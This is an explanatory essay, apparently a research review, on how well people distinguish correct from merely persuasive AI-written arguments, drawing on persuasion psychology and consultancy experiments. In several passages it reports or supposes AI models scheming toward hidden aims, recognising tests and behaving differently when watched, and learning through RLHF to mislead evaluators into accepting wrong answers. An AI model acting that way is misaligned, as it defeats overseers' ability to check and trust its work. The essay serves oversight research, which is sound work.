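# Persuasiveness and correctness in human judgment of arguments from AI systems

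## What does it mean for a judge to follow the truth rather than the presentation?

Researchers who study the persuasiveness of AI-written arguments want to know whether people accept them because the conclusions are correct or because the text is well written. Often both are true, but a system can argue well for something false, and a correct argument can be so badly written that nobody believes it. Psychologists have studied persuasion between people for decades, and they and AI researchers now run experiments in which the adviser is a machine. This matters for AI safety because nobody can directly test some of the most important claims about an AI system, so people have to decide whether to believe an argument.

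In mathematics, an AI can sometimes settle a question without persuading anyone. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and, later that day, OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of computation. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To get the permanent of a table with n rows and n columns, one picks an entry from every row so that no two share a column, multiplies the entries together, and adds up the products for all the ways of picking. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of some of the products. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, although there are fast methods for the determinant, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent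 grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The paper is 70 pages long and comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks a proof written in a formal language and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean version is roughly 73,000 lines long and that Anthropic published it before any mathematician had checked the proof by hand. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) judges that the Lean versions of the two companies' proofs certify correctness well beyond what a journal would normally require.

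The proof checker Lean tests whether each step of a proof is valid, regardless of how well the proof is written up. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the paper was hard to read. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years and found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". A human referee might well have sent it back.

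A person still has to make one judgment, which is whether the formal statement matches the theorem the paper announces. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zeros satisfy the equation. The checker would reject any proof of that version. A more likely error is a valid proof of something weaker than the announced theorem. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Reading a statement usually takes much less work than reading a proof, though for some theorems the definitions alone fill thousands of lines.

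Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority, and that Friedman does not know the result is true until after studying it. This seems right about understanding, but mathematicians relied on authority before proof checkers existed. Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) a habit of assuming that a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, and admits to having given up on some famous proofs and trusted the authors. Trusting Lean also means relying on an authority, but at least the eloquence of an argument does not affect whether Lean accepts it.

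A different kind of AI-written argument might conclude that a new model will be honest when people rely on it for work they cannot check, because it behaved honestly in thousands of test situations. That may be true. But the model may have recognised the tests, or the tests may have left out the situations in which it would lie, and no program can rule this out by checking the argument line by line. Experiments cannot settle the question either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that a developer cannot safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests. Somebody then has to judge how much the stand-ins reveal, and the argument could convince that person even if it is wrong.

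### The terms, in one example

A physics puzzle helps define the terms. A boat is floating on a small pond, and the question is whether the water level rises or falls when someone drops the boat's anchor overboard and it sinks to the bottom. The level falls. In the boat, the anchor pushed aside its own weight in water, but on the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume, which is less water because iron is denser. The wrong answer also has a decent argument, which is that the anchor now takes up room in the pond, so the water must rise.

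The *judge* is the person, or sometimes the weaker AI model, who decides whether an argument's conclusion is correct. Here the judge is a student who must choose "rise" or "fall" after talking to a chatbot. A conclusion's *correctness* does not depend on the judge, so "fall" is correct even if every student in the class picks "rise". *Persuasion* is the change an argument causes in the judge's belief, as when a student who leaned towards "fall" comes away believing "rise". *Prior belief* is what the judge thought about the claim before reading the argument, such as a 60% hunch that the level falls.

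An experimenter can test what students respond to by having the chatbot argue for the correct answer, "fall", with half of them and for the incorrect answer, "rise", with the other half. Suppose 80% of the first group accept "fall" and 40% of the second accept "rise". The *false acceptance rate*, the share of incorrect claims that judges accept as correct, is 40%. The *truth advantage*, the acceptance rate for correct claims minus the false acceptance rate, is 40 percentage points.

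That comparison is only fair if the chatbot tries equally hard both times, since otherwise it measures the chatbot's effort. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) met this condition by telling a language model to persuade the participant as effectively as possible, whether the answer it had to defend was true or false. In their first experiment, each participant discussed five reasoning questions with the model. On the last question, 76% adopted the model's answer when it was true and 82% when it was false. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, so there was no sign of a truth advantage on that question.

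*Calibration* is the match between how sure judges are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated student feels 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about seventy will be right. In the same experiment, participants became less calibrated after a short conversation. Before the last conversation, they reported an average confidence of 21%, on a scale where Jones and colleagues treat zero as entirely unsure, and 51% had the right answer. They were close to guessing and seemed largely aware of it. After talking for about a minute, their confidence was 76%, and 47% were right.

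Experiments in this field often use debate or consultancy. In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The student would hear one AI argue for "rise" and another for "fall", and each could attack the other's reasoning. In *consultancy*, the usual comparison, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides. The student might hear only the argument for "rise". Whether adding the second AI improves the judge's decision is an empirical question.

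*Training on human approval* means adjusting a model so that people rate its answers more highly, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If students give better marks to the tidy explanation of why the water rises, training will make that explanation more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes experiments in which such training raised evaluators' approval but not necessarily correctness, and evaluators afterwards accepted substantially more wrong answers as correct.

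### Why overall accuracy can mislead

If we grade a judge by counting correct verdicts, the score depends heavily on the mix of true and false claims. When 90 of 100 claims are true, a reviewer who accepts everything is right 90 times without ever catching an error. The class of students from the pond example, who accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, would accept 72 of the 90 true claims and reject 6 of the 10 false ones, for a lower score of 78.

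| Share of claims that are true | Accuracy of a judge who accepts everything | Accuracy of a judge who accepts 80% of true and 40% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 62% |

Each judge behaves the same way in every row, and only the claims change. A judge who rejects every claim would show the reverse pattern and look excellent in the bottom row.

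A reviewer who approves everything an AI system produces will score higher on accuracy as the system improves, despite never catching a mistake. Overall accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although accepting a false assurance that a system is safe may do far more harm than doubting a true one. Experimenters therefore need to measure separately how often reviewers accept true claims and how often they accept false ones. Studies that do so are much more informative than those that report only overall accuracy.

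### What being convinced is worth

With both rates in hand one can work out something that neither gives alone: how likely a claim is to be true, given that the judge found the argument for it convincing. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true before anyone hears the argument, *t* the share of true claims that convince the judge, and *f* the share of false claims that do, which is the false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

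$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{convinced}) = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The numerator counts the true claims that convince the judge, and the denominator counts all the claims that do. If a judge with the rates from the pond example sees 100 claims, half of them true, 40 of the 50 true claims and 20 of the 50 false ones will convince the judge. Of those 60 convincing claims, 40 are true, so a claim that convinces the judge has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50% before the judge assessed it.

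Now suppose only 20 of the 100 claims are true. The judge is convinced by 16 of them and by 32 of the 80 false ones, so only 16 of the 48 convincing claims, or 33%, are true. The judge is as discerning as before and may feel just as sure. How much judges should trust their own conviction therefore depends on how often claims of that sort are true, which the argument itself may not reveal. The judge's prior belief is an estimate of this rate, *p*, and it can be a poor one.

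The same calculation is easier in odds. Being convinced multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *t*/*f*, which in this example is 2. Even odds become two to one, and odds of one to four become one to two. If true and false arguments convince equally often, the ratio is 1, and being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true. This holds whether both rates are 10% or 95%, so even a judge who is very hard to convince may learn nothing from having been convinced.

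The figures from Jones and colleagues come close to this case. By design, the model was right on the last question for about half of the participants. Participants accepted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Acceptance would therefore move the chance that the answer was right from 50% to 48%, which is practically no change. A persuaded participant had no more reason than before to think the model's answer was true, although the average participant had become far more confident.

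The truth advantage in percentage points does not by itself determine how strongly a judge's acceptance supports a claim, because that depends on the ratio of the judge's acceptance rates for true and false claims. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has an advantage of 40 points, as does one who accepts 45% and 5%. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, acceptance by the first judge raises that chance to 67%, and acceptance by the second raises it to 90%. The second judge rejects more than half of the true claims, but that may be acceptable when the main concern is avoiding false acceptances.

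Both rates also depend on who made the argument. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives the example of a police investigator who listens to a suspect's alibi. The investigator believes the story partly because it is detailed and consistent, and the suspect, Bob, could hardly have invented so much without a slip. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have, and the same story would be much weaker evidence because a false version would have been just as detailed and consistent. In the formula, *f* would have risen to equal *t*. People have learned over a lifetime roughly how hard it is for another person to make up a coherent, technical, well-organised case for something untrue. They have no comparable experience with AI systems, so a habit of trusting detail that served them well with human authors could fail without any outward sign.

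Training on human approval can have the same effect. Suppose it makes a model better at explaining true answers, so that *t* rises from 80% to 90%, and improves even more its ability to make wrong answers look right, so that *f* rises from 40% to 75%. The judge is convinced more often and does better on true claims, but being convinced now raises a 50% chance that a claim is true to only about 55%.

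### Claims that only argument can decide

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, and people can check whether it rose. In the sciences and mathematics, people can check ideas with experiments and formal methods, and experts have a good record of reaching agreement. The third kind is conceptual research, where people have to rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism, and some political debate, where humanity's record is much weaker.

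A *conceptual alignment claim* is a claim of this last kind about whether an AI's aims are safe. It rests on argument because no available experiment or proof decides it, though the argument may well draw on experiments. Suppose researchers deliberately build a model with a hidden aim and find a technique that exposes it. How much does their success bear on whether the next, more capable model is scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective? Bowkis and colleagues use a question of this form to show where judgment comes in, since every measurement could be right and the answer would still be open. Another example from their paper is the claim that the persona selection model is the correct framework for understanding how AI agents behave. This model holds, roughly, that an AI acts as a character that training has selected from the many it could play. Anyone who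 accepts it will interpret a good deal of other evidence differently as a result.

The definition says "available" because someone may later invent a test. Until then, a reviewer can judge only the argument itself, and there may soon be a great many arguments to review. Carlsmith expects that AI labour could speed up the development of more capable systems, and worries that safety work will fall behind if it depends on human researchers, who are slower and scarcer. This worry motivates the proposal to have AI systems do alignment research, including the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues, who doubt that the plan is as safe as it looks, describe how it might proceed. Each generation of AI agents helps estimate the chance that the next generation is not scheming. At first, people put the estimate together from experiments the agents ran. Later, the agents assemble more of it themselves,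 and the human researchers become more like a funding body that reads the results of its grants.

Someone who applies Bayes' rule too simply can be misled by the number of papers supporting a claim. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rest on the same unstated assumption, the persona selection model. If, as in the earlier example, the claim starts at 20% and being convinced by one paper doubles the odds, ten independent papers multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability above 99%. But if all ten depend entirely on the shared assumption, the other nine add nothing to the first, and the probability should still be 33%. A reviewer who had read all ten and found each convincing would have trouble telling whether they were independent.

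The reviewer would also be reading work by AI systems trained to win approval. This training removes the mistakes that human raters notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes therefore tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

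## How do people tell good arguments from bad ones?

Psychologists were studying how people judge arguments long before AI systems wrote any. In most of their experiments, people rate good arguments above bad ones, but their existing beliefs often affect their ratings more than the quality of the argument does. People judge arguments much better on some logic puzzles, where one person with the right answer can usually convince a whole group.

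### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, or reject it because its conclusion is not, regardless of whether the reasoning is good. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, short arguments that draw a conclusion about two categories from two premises. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, so researchers can be certain whether a participant has judged it correctly.

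Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages that each contained two premises, and asked whether a conclusion followed. One argument was roughly this: no cigarettes are cheap, but some addictive things are, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is valid, because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. Another argument swapped the terms in the premises and kept the conclusion: no addictive things are cheap, but some cigarettes are, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is still true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow for every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

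The students accepted believable conclusions 92% of the time whether or not they followed. Two further experiments gave a similar picture:

| Share of conclusions accepted | Believable, valid | Believable, invalid | Unbelievable, valid | Unbelievable, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 92% | 46% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 66% | 62% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 67% | 53% | 6% |

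In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions just as often when the argument was invalid as when it was valid. But they accepted unbelievable conclusions almost six times as often when the argument was valid. In their explanations, students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion tended to mention the premises, while those who rejected it tended to bring up irrelevant information.

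Stricter instructions do not reliably remove belief bias. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues emphasised that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage, and the students still accepted two thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions. *Debiasing by Instruction* also describes an experiment in which the bias persisted despite instructions that stressed logical necessity, although an earlier study had found otherwise.

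Psychologists long took such results to mean that people reason more carefully when they doubt a conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) tested this with data from 22 studies and 993 people. In its model, readers form an impression of an argument's strength and accept the argument if that impression passes a threshold. Overall, people told valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not the conclusion was believable, though this varied with reasoning ability. Believable conclusions seem mainly to lower the threshold for accepting an argument.

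A lower threshold for accepting arguments still makes acceptance weaker evidence that an argument is valid. Suppose a strict reader accepts 39% of valid arguments and 10% of invalid ones. In this model, a lenient reader who is equally good at telling them apart might accept 89% and 60%. The strict reader's acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is valid by almost four, while the lenient reader's multiplies them by only 1.5. People therefore learn least from finding an argument convincing when they already liked its conclusion.

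Few people argue in syllogisms, however. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) used short political arguments like those people post on social media. Participants first rated how true they found eight claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each. The good arguments summarised evidence from an educational website that covers both sides. The bad ones had flaws such as restating the claim or appealing to popularity. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but they also rated arguments higher when they agreed with them. In the first experiment, agreement had roughly three times as large an effect as argument quality, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

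For another experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences, reordered to reach opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their own politics. Since the evidence was practically identical, the conclusion must have made the difference. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, also found that people rated such arguments above ones that merely cited a famous supporter. The contradictory arguments were only 75 words long, but each sentence sounded reasonable by itself, and many readers apparently did not check whether the sentences were consistent with each other.

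The influence of prior beliefs has replicated, though mostly in studies by overlapping teams. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, repeated the task with 112 Americans. On a six-point scale, people who were surest a claim was true rated arguments for it about 1.2 points higher than people who were surest it was false. Good arguments were rated 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found that prior attitudes had a similar influence on how 840 British adults rated arguments about immigration. I would not read much into the exact ratio between the effects of belief and argument quality. The belief effect compares people at the extremes of the belief scale, while the quality effect depends on how bad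 the experimenters made the bad arguments, so worse ones would have made quality look more important.

Letting prior beliefs affect how one judges an argument can be reasonable. Someone who reads a tidy argument for a perpetual motion machine should assume it contains an error even before finding one, and Fortnow similarly presumes that new proofs are wrong. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a Bayesian model in which prior beliefs properly affect how good an argument seems. But they asked judges to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. If judges call an argument strong because its conclusion seems likely, and then become surer of the conclusion because the argument was strong, they have counted the same belief twice.

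People may also look harder for faults in arguments they dislike. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people judged arguments as weaker when they went against their prior beliefs, and that the size and form of this bias depended on whether people felt strongly about the subject.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Around 1980, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to describe when people examine arguments carefully and what happens when they don't. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People with the motivation and ability to do this take the central route to persuasion, and whether they change their minds depends largely on the quality of the arguments. Other people take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise.

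In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the idea on 145 University of Missouri students. Each student heard a recorded case for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. Half believed the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the rest believed it was ten years away. Some heard strong arguments, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. Others heard weak ones, for instance that a friend of the author had taken one and now had a prestigious academic job. The experimenters attributed the message either to a commission under a Princeton professor or to a high-school class.

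Argument quality influenced students more if the exam might affect them, and the source influenced the other students more. Chaiken (1980) had already found a similar pattern with the number of arguments and the speaker's likability. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, reports the pattern again for magazine advertisements, where a celebrity endorsement had more effect on people with little interest in the product.

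The students in the exam study also judged the author by the arguments, rating the author's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. They rated the Princeton professor's commission only about one point higher than the high-school class. A persuasive text can evidently make its author look like an expert, and a reader who then trusts the text because of that apparent expertise has no new evidence.

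These experiments were small, with about 18 students for each combination of conditions in the exam study. In a related study, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported in 1983 that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Many Labs 3, a replication project, repeated that experiment with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, participants found strong arguments more compelling, but argument strength explained only about 3% of the variation. The project found no reliable sign that argument strength mattered more to people who enjoy thinking.

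Petty and others then revised the procedure and recovered the original pattern. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) tried the revised version with 1,219 people at nine sites and also found the pattern, but it was much weaker than in the study they were repeating. Readers who like to think probably do pay more attention to argument quality than other readers, but the difference is smaller than the early work suggested.

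It is harder to say whether such readers get closer to the truth. Petty and colleagues used a pretest to choose their arguments, counting those that prompted mostly favourable thoughts as strong and those that prompted mostly objections as weak. "Strong" therefore meant convincing to students who thought about the argument. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) describes an experiment in which Areni and Lutz had people rate Petty and Cacioppo's material. The strong and weak arguments differed in how desirable the promised outcome was, but not in how likely it was to follow. A false argument that holds up when people think about it would count as strong by this standard, and it might persuade careful readers most.

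### Repetition, fluency and scientific decoration

Some features make a claim more convincing without adding evidence, and repetition is the best established of these. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), students rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements did not rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it occurs with both true and false statements.

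People tend to find a statement more believable when it is repeated. The usual explanation is *fluency*, how easily a person reads and processes a text. Familiar statements are easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, since people tend to hear a fact more often than any particular error about it. But in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made even statements that contradicted something the participants knew seem truer.

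The effect of repetition on perceived truth replicates well. *The Truth About the Truth*, a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), estimated it at between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. In a preregistered study, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) found that it was small but still present a month after the first reading. A reviewer who sees the same assumption in paper after paper may find it plausible partly because it is familiar.

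Other evidence that fluency affects judgment is weaker. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that a hard-to-read typeface made students more careful, so that they did better on trick questions. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found no such benefit. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) tested another kind of ease by asking people to come up with either two or six reasons when judging news headlines. Coming up with six was harder, but it made practically no difference to how credible people found the news. The combined sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

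Irrelevant scientific detail can make a bad explanation seem better. Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, showed people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without an uninformative remark about the brain. The remark made the circular explanations in particular seem better to lay readers and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people similarly prefer explanations in other sciences that mention a more fundamental process, even when it is irrelevant. Their participants could still clearly tell good explanations from bad ones, as Deans-Browne and colleagues note. An early report found that pictures of brains made articles more convincing, but Michael and colleagues (2013) found little or no effect in ten replications with nearly 2,000 people.

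Technical language has mixed effects. Eriksson (2012), in *The Nonsense Math Effect*, added a meaningless equation to research abstracts. Readers with postgraduate degrees in fields such as the humanities and social sciences then thought better of the research, while those with training in mathematics, science or technology did not. People judging work from an unfamiliar field therefore seem more likely to be misled by such additions. But Oppenheimer (2006) found that needlessly long words made authors seem less intelligent.

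### The case for human judgment

Although people can misjudge arguments in many ways, they rely on argument to get at the truth in science and in court, as Hahn observes in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose an explanation called the argumentative theory, in which reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade one another and evaluate other people's attempts at persuasion.

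A speaker trying to persuade others benefits from looking for reasons only on their own side, and can start with a fairly weak one because listeners will object if they want something better. Listeners benefit from being able to tell good reasons from bad, because this lets them learn from others without being easy to exploit. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, and more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Most experiments on reasoning test people alone, with nobody to object to a poor argument.

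In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche and colleagues had participants solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers. Participants later evaluated what they took to be other people's arguments, one of which was really their own. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

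An earlier paper by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), comes closer to measuring a truth advantage. Participants answered reasoning problems and then read an argument for a different answer. Many switched when the new answer was right, and hardly any did when it was wrong. The most confident participants changed their minds as often as the least confident. When participants discussed the problems in groups, the person with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident.

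Distrusting a speaker may not make people much worse at evaluating the speaker's arguments. Trouche, Shao and Mercier (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments*, found that people were sometimes less likely to accept a sound argument from a source they distrusted. This seemed to be because they spent less time considering the argument, not because they judged it differently once they considered it.

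### Demonstrability

The problems in these experiments had answers that someone could prove in a few sentences. One example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

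The correct answer is E and 7, but most people choose E alone, or E and 4. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number. The K is irrelevant because the rule is only about vowels.

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that only 9% of students solved a version of this puzzle alone, while 75% of groups of five or six did. If each member has a 9% chance of knowing the answer, only about 40% of such groups will contain anyone who knows it at the start. Even if those people always persuaded the rest of their group, that would account for only about half of the groups that solved the puzzle. In the other successful groups, discussion must have helped people find an answer that none of them had at the start.

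The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when a correct member can win over a group. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, give four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

1. The group shares a system, such as arithmetic or logic, for deciding what is correct.
2. The available information is enough to find the answer within that system.
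3. Members who could not find the answer themselves understand the system well enough to recognise a correct answer.
4. The member who has the answer is able and willing to explain it, and has the time.

On mathematical problems whose answers can be demonstrated, a group usually needs only one correct member to reach the right answer, a pattern known as "truth wins". On general-knowledge questions, where proof is harder, the correct member typically needs the support of a second member. On matters of judgment, the majority tends to prevail. Many questions fall between these extremes because their answers can be only partly demonstrated.

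The card puzzle meets all the conditions. The group agrees that a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and nobody needs more information. To convince someone who left out the 7, a member can ask what would happen if the 7 had an A on the back. The listener can work out the answer without trusting the speaker, and the speaker's eloquence hardly matters.

The question in the exam study was whether a university would educate its students better by making them pass a comprehensive exam. It may well have a true answer, but people disagree about what a better education is, so they have no shared system for settling the question. They also lack information, such as whether test scores at the other universities rose for some unrelated reason. A student who happens to be right can give reasons, but none as decisive as an A on the back of the 7. Listeners have to judge how plausible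 the whole case seems, so their prior beliefs and the reputation of the source can influence them much more. A reviewer faces much the same problem when deciding how much finding a planted aim in one model reveals about the next model.

Demonstrability also depends on the audience. A logician could easily have shown Evans and colleagues' students that their believable conclusion didn't follow, by pointing out that all the addictive things might be expensive cigarettes. But the students were working alone, and many of them didn't think of this. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment also answered reasoning questions, and most accepted a wrong answer when the model argued for it. They had only a short conversation and nobody to argue for the other answer.

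## Do people believe an AI adviser more when it is right?

Experimenters can measure a truth advantage through consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that the experimenters know to be right or wrong. People accept right answers far more often than wrong ones in some experiments and equally often in others. Part of this difference comes from how much the participants already knew, which is easy to mistake for skill at judging arguments.

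### Persuaders in a paid quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them. The quiz-takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

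A follow-up used the model DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced some forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly.

| Persuader | Quiz taken alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
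| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

People chose the right answer 82% of the time when Claude argued for it and the wrong answer 45% of the time when Claude argued for that, a truth advantage of 37.5 points. People who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points. Claude moved people towards whichever answer it defended and left the gap slightly smaller. Averaged over good and bad advice, people who talked to Claude got about 69% of the questions right, roughly the same as those who took the quiz alone.

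People were easier to correct than to mislead, once the number of answers that could change in each direction is taken into account. Only 30% of answers were wrong to begin with, so honest persuasion could raise the score by at most 30 points, while deception could lower it by 70. Claude raised it by 12.2 points when honest and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive, so on balance it corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. For the human persuaders, the figures are 26% and 11%. Liu and colleagues warn that the high starting score may have made deception look more powerful than honest persuasion.

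Claude moved people further than the paid humans did in both directions, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it expressed more conviction. They counted words in the chats and found that Claude used more words like "absolutely" and "completely". Persuaders who used such words more often were more successful. In a statistical model, Claude's greater use of them accounted for about 1.5 points of the roughly eight-point difference between how often people followed Claude and how often they followed the humans. Cautious words like "maybe" made no measurable difference.

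Emphatic wording can be only a small part of the explanation, because DeepSeek used the same emphatic words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the humans, so it gave people much more to consider. Nobody varied the wording while keeping the arguments fixed, so it is hard to separate the effect of sounding certain from the effect of saying more.

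### Learning whom to trust

People who use the same AI system repeatedly might learn to discount it if it keeps being wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, the first of which was cited earlier as an example of a missing truth advantage. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, which were hard enough that people got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each.

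The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. It sided with the participant's answer in two of the four conversations, so that people could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's answer.

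In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the answers. The table gives the share who accepted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
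| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made practically no difference. With feedback, people became warier of an adviser that kept being wrong, but 61% still followed it on the fifth question after seeing it be wrong four times. They had been especially unsure about that question, so many may have felt they had no better basis for an answer.

To remove this excuse in the third experiment, Jones and colleagues chose as the fifth question the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who followed it gave up a correct belief. The experimenters also randomly assigned the 420 students to receive feedback or not.

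With feedback, 67% of students followed an adviser that had been right all four times, and 21% followed one that had been wrong all four times. Without feedback, 38% followed the adviser that had always been right and 48% followed the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All of these figures are false acceptance rates, so in the first pair, people's greater trust in the better adviser made them more likely to accept a false claim. After feedback taught people that one adviser was reliable, it argued for something false and persuaded more than three times as many people to give up the correct answer as the adviser with the bad record did. In the first experiment, the 24 people who heard a false claim from a previously perfect adviser accepted it 96% of the time. A track record is good evidence only if the adviser keeps behaving as before. Someone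 who tests an AI on questions with known answers, and then relies on it for questions without known answers, is assuming that it will.

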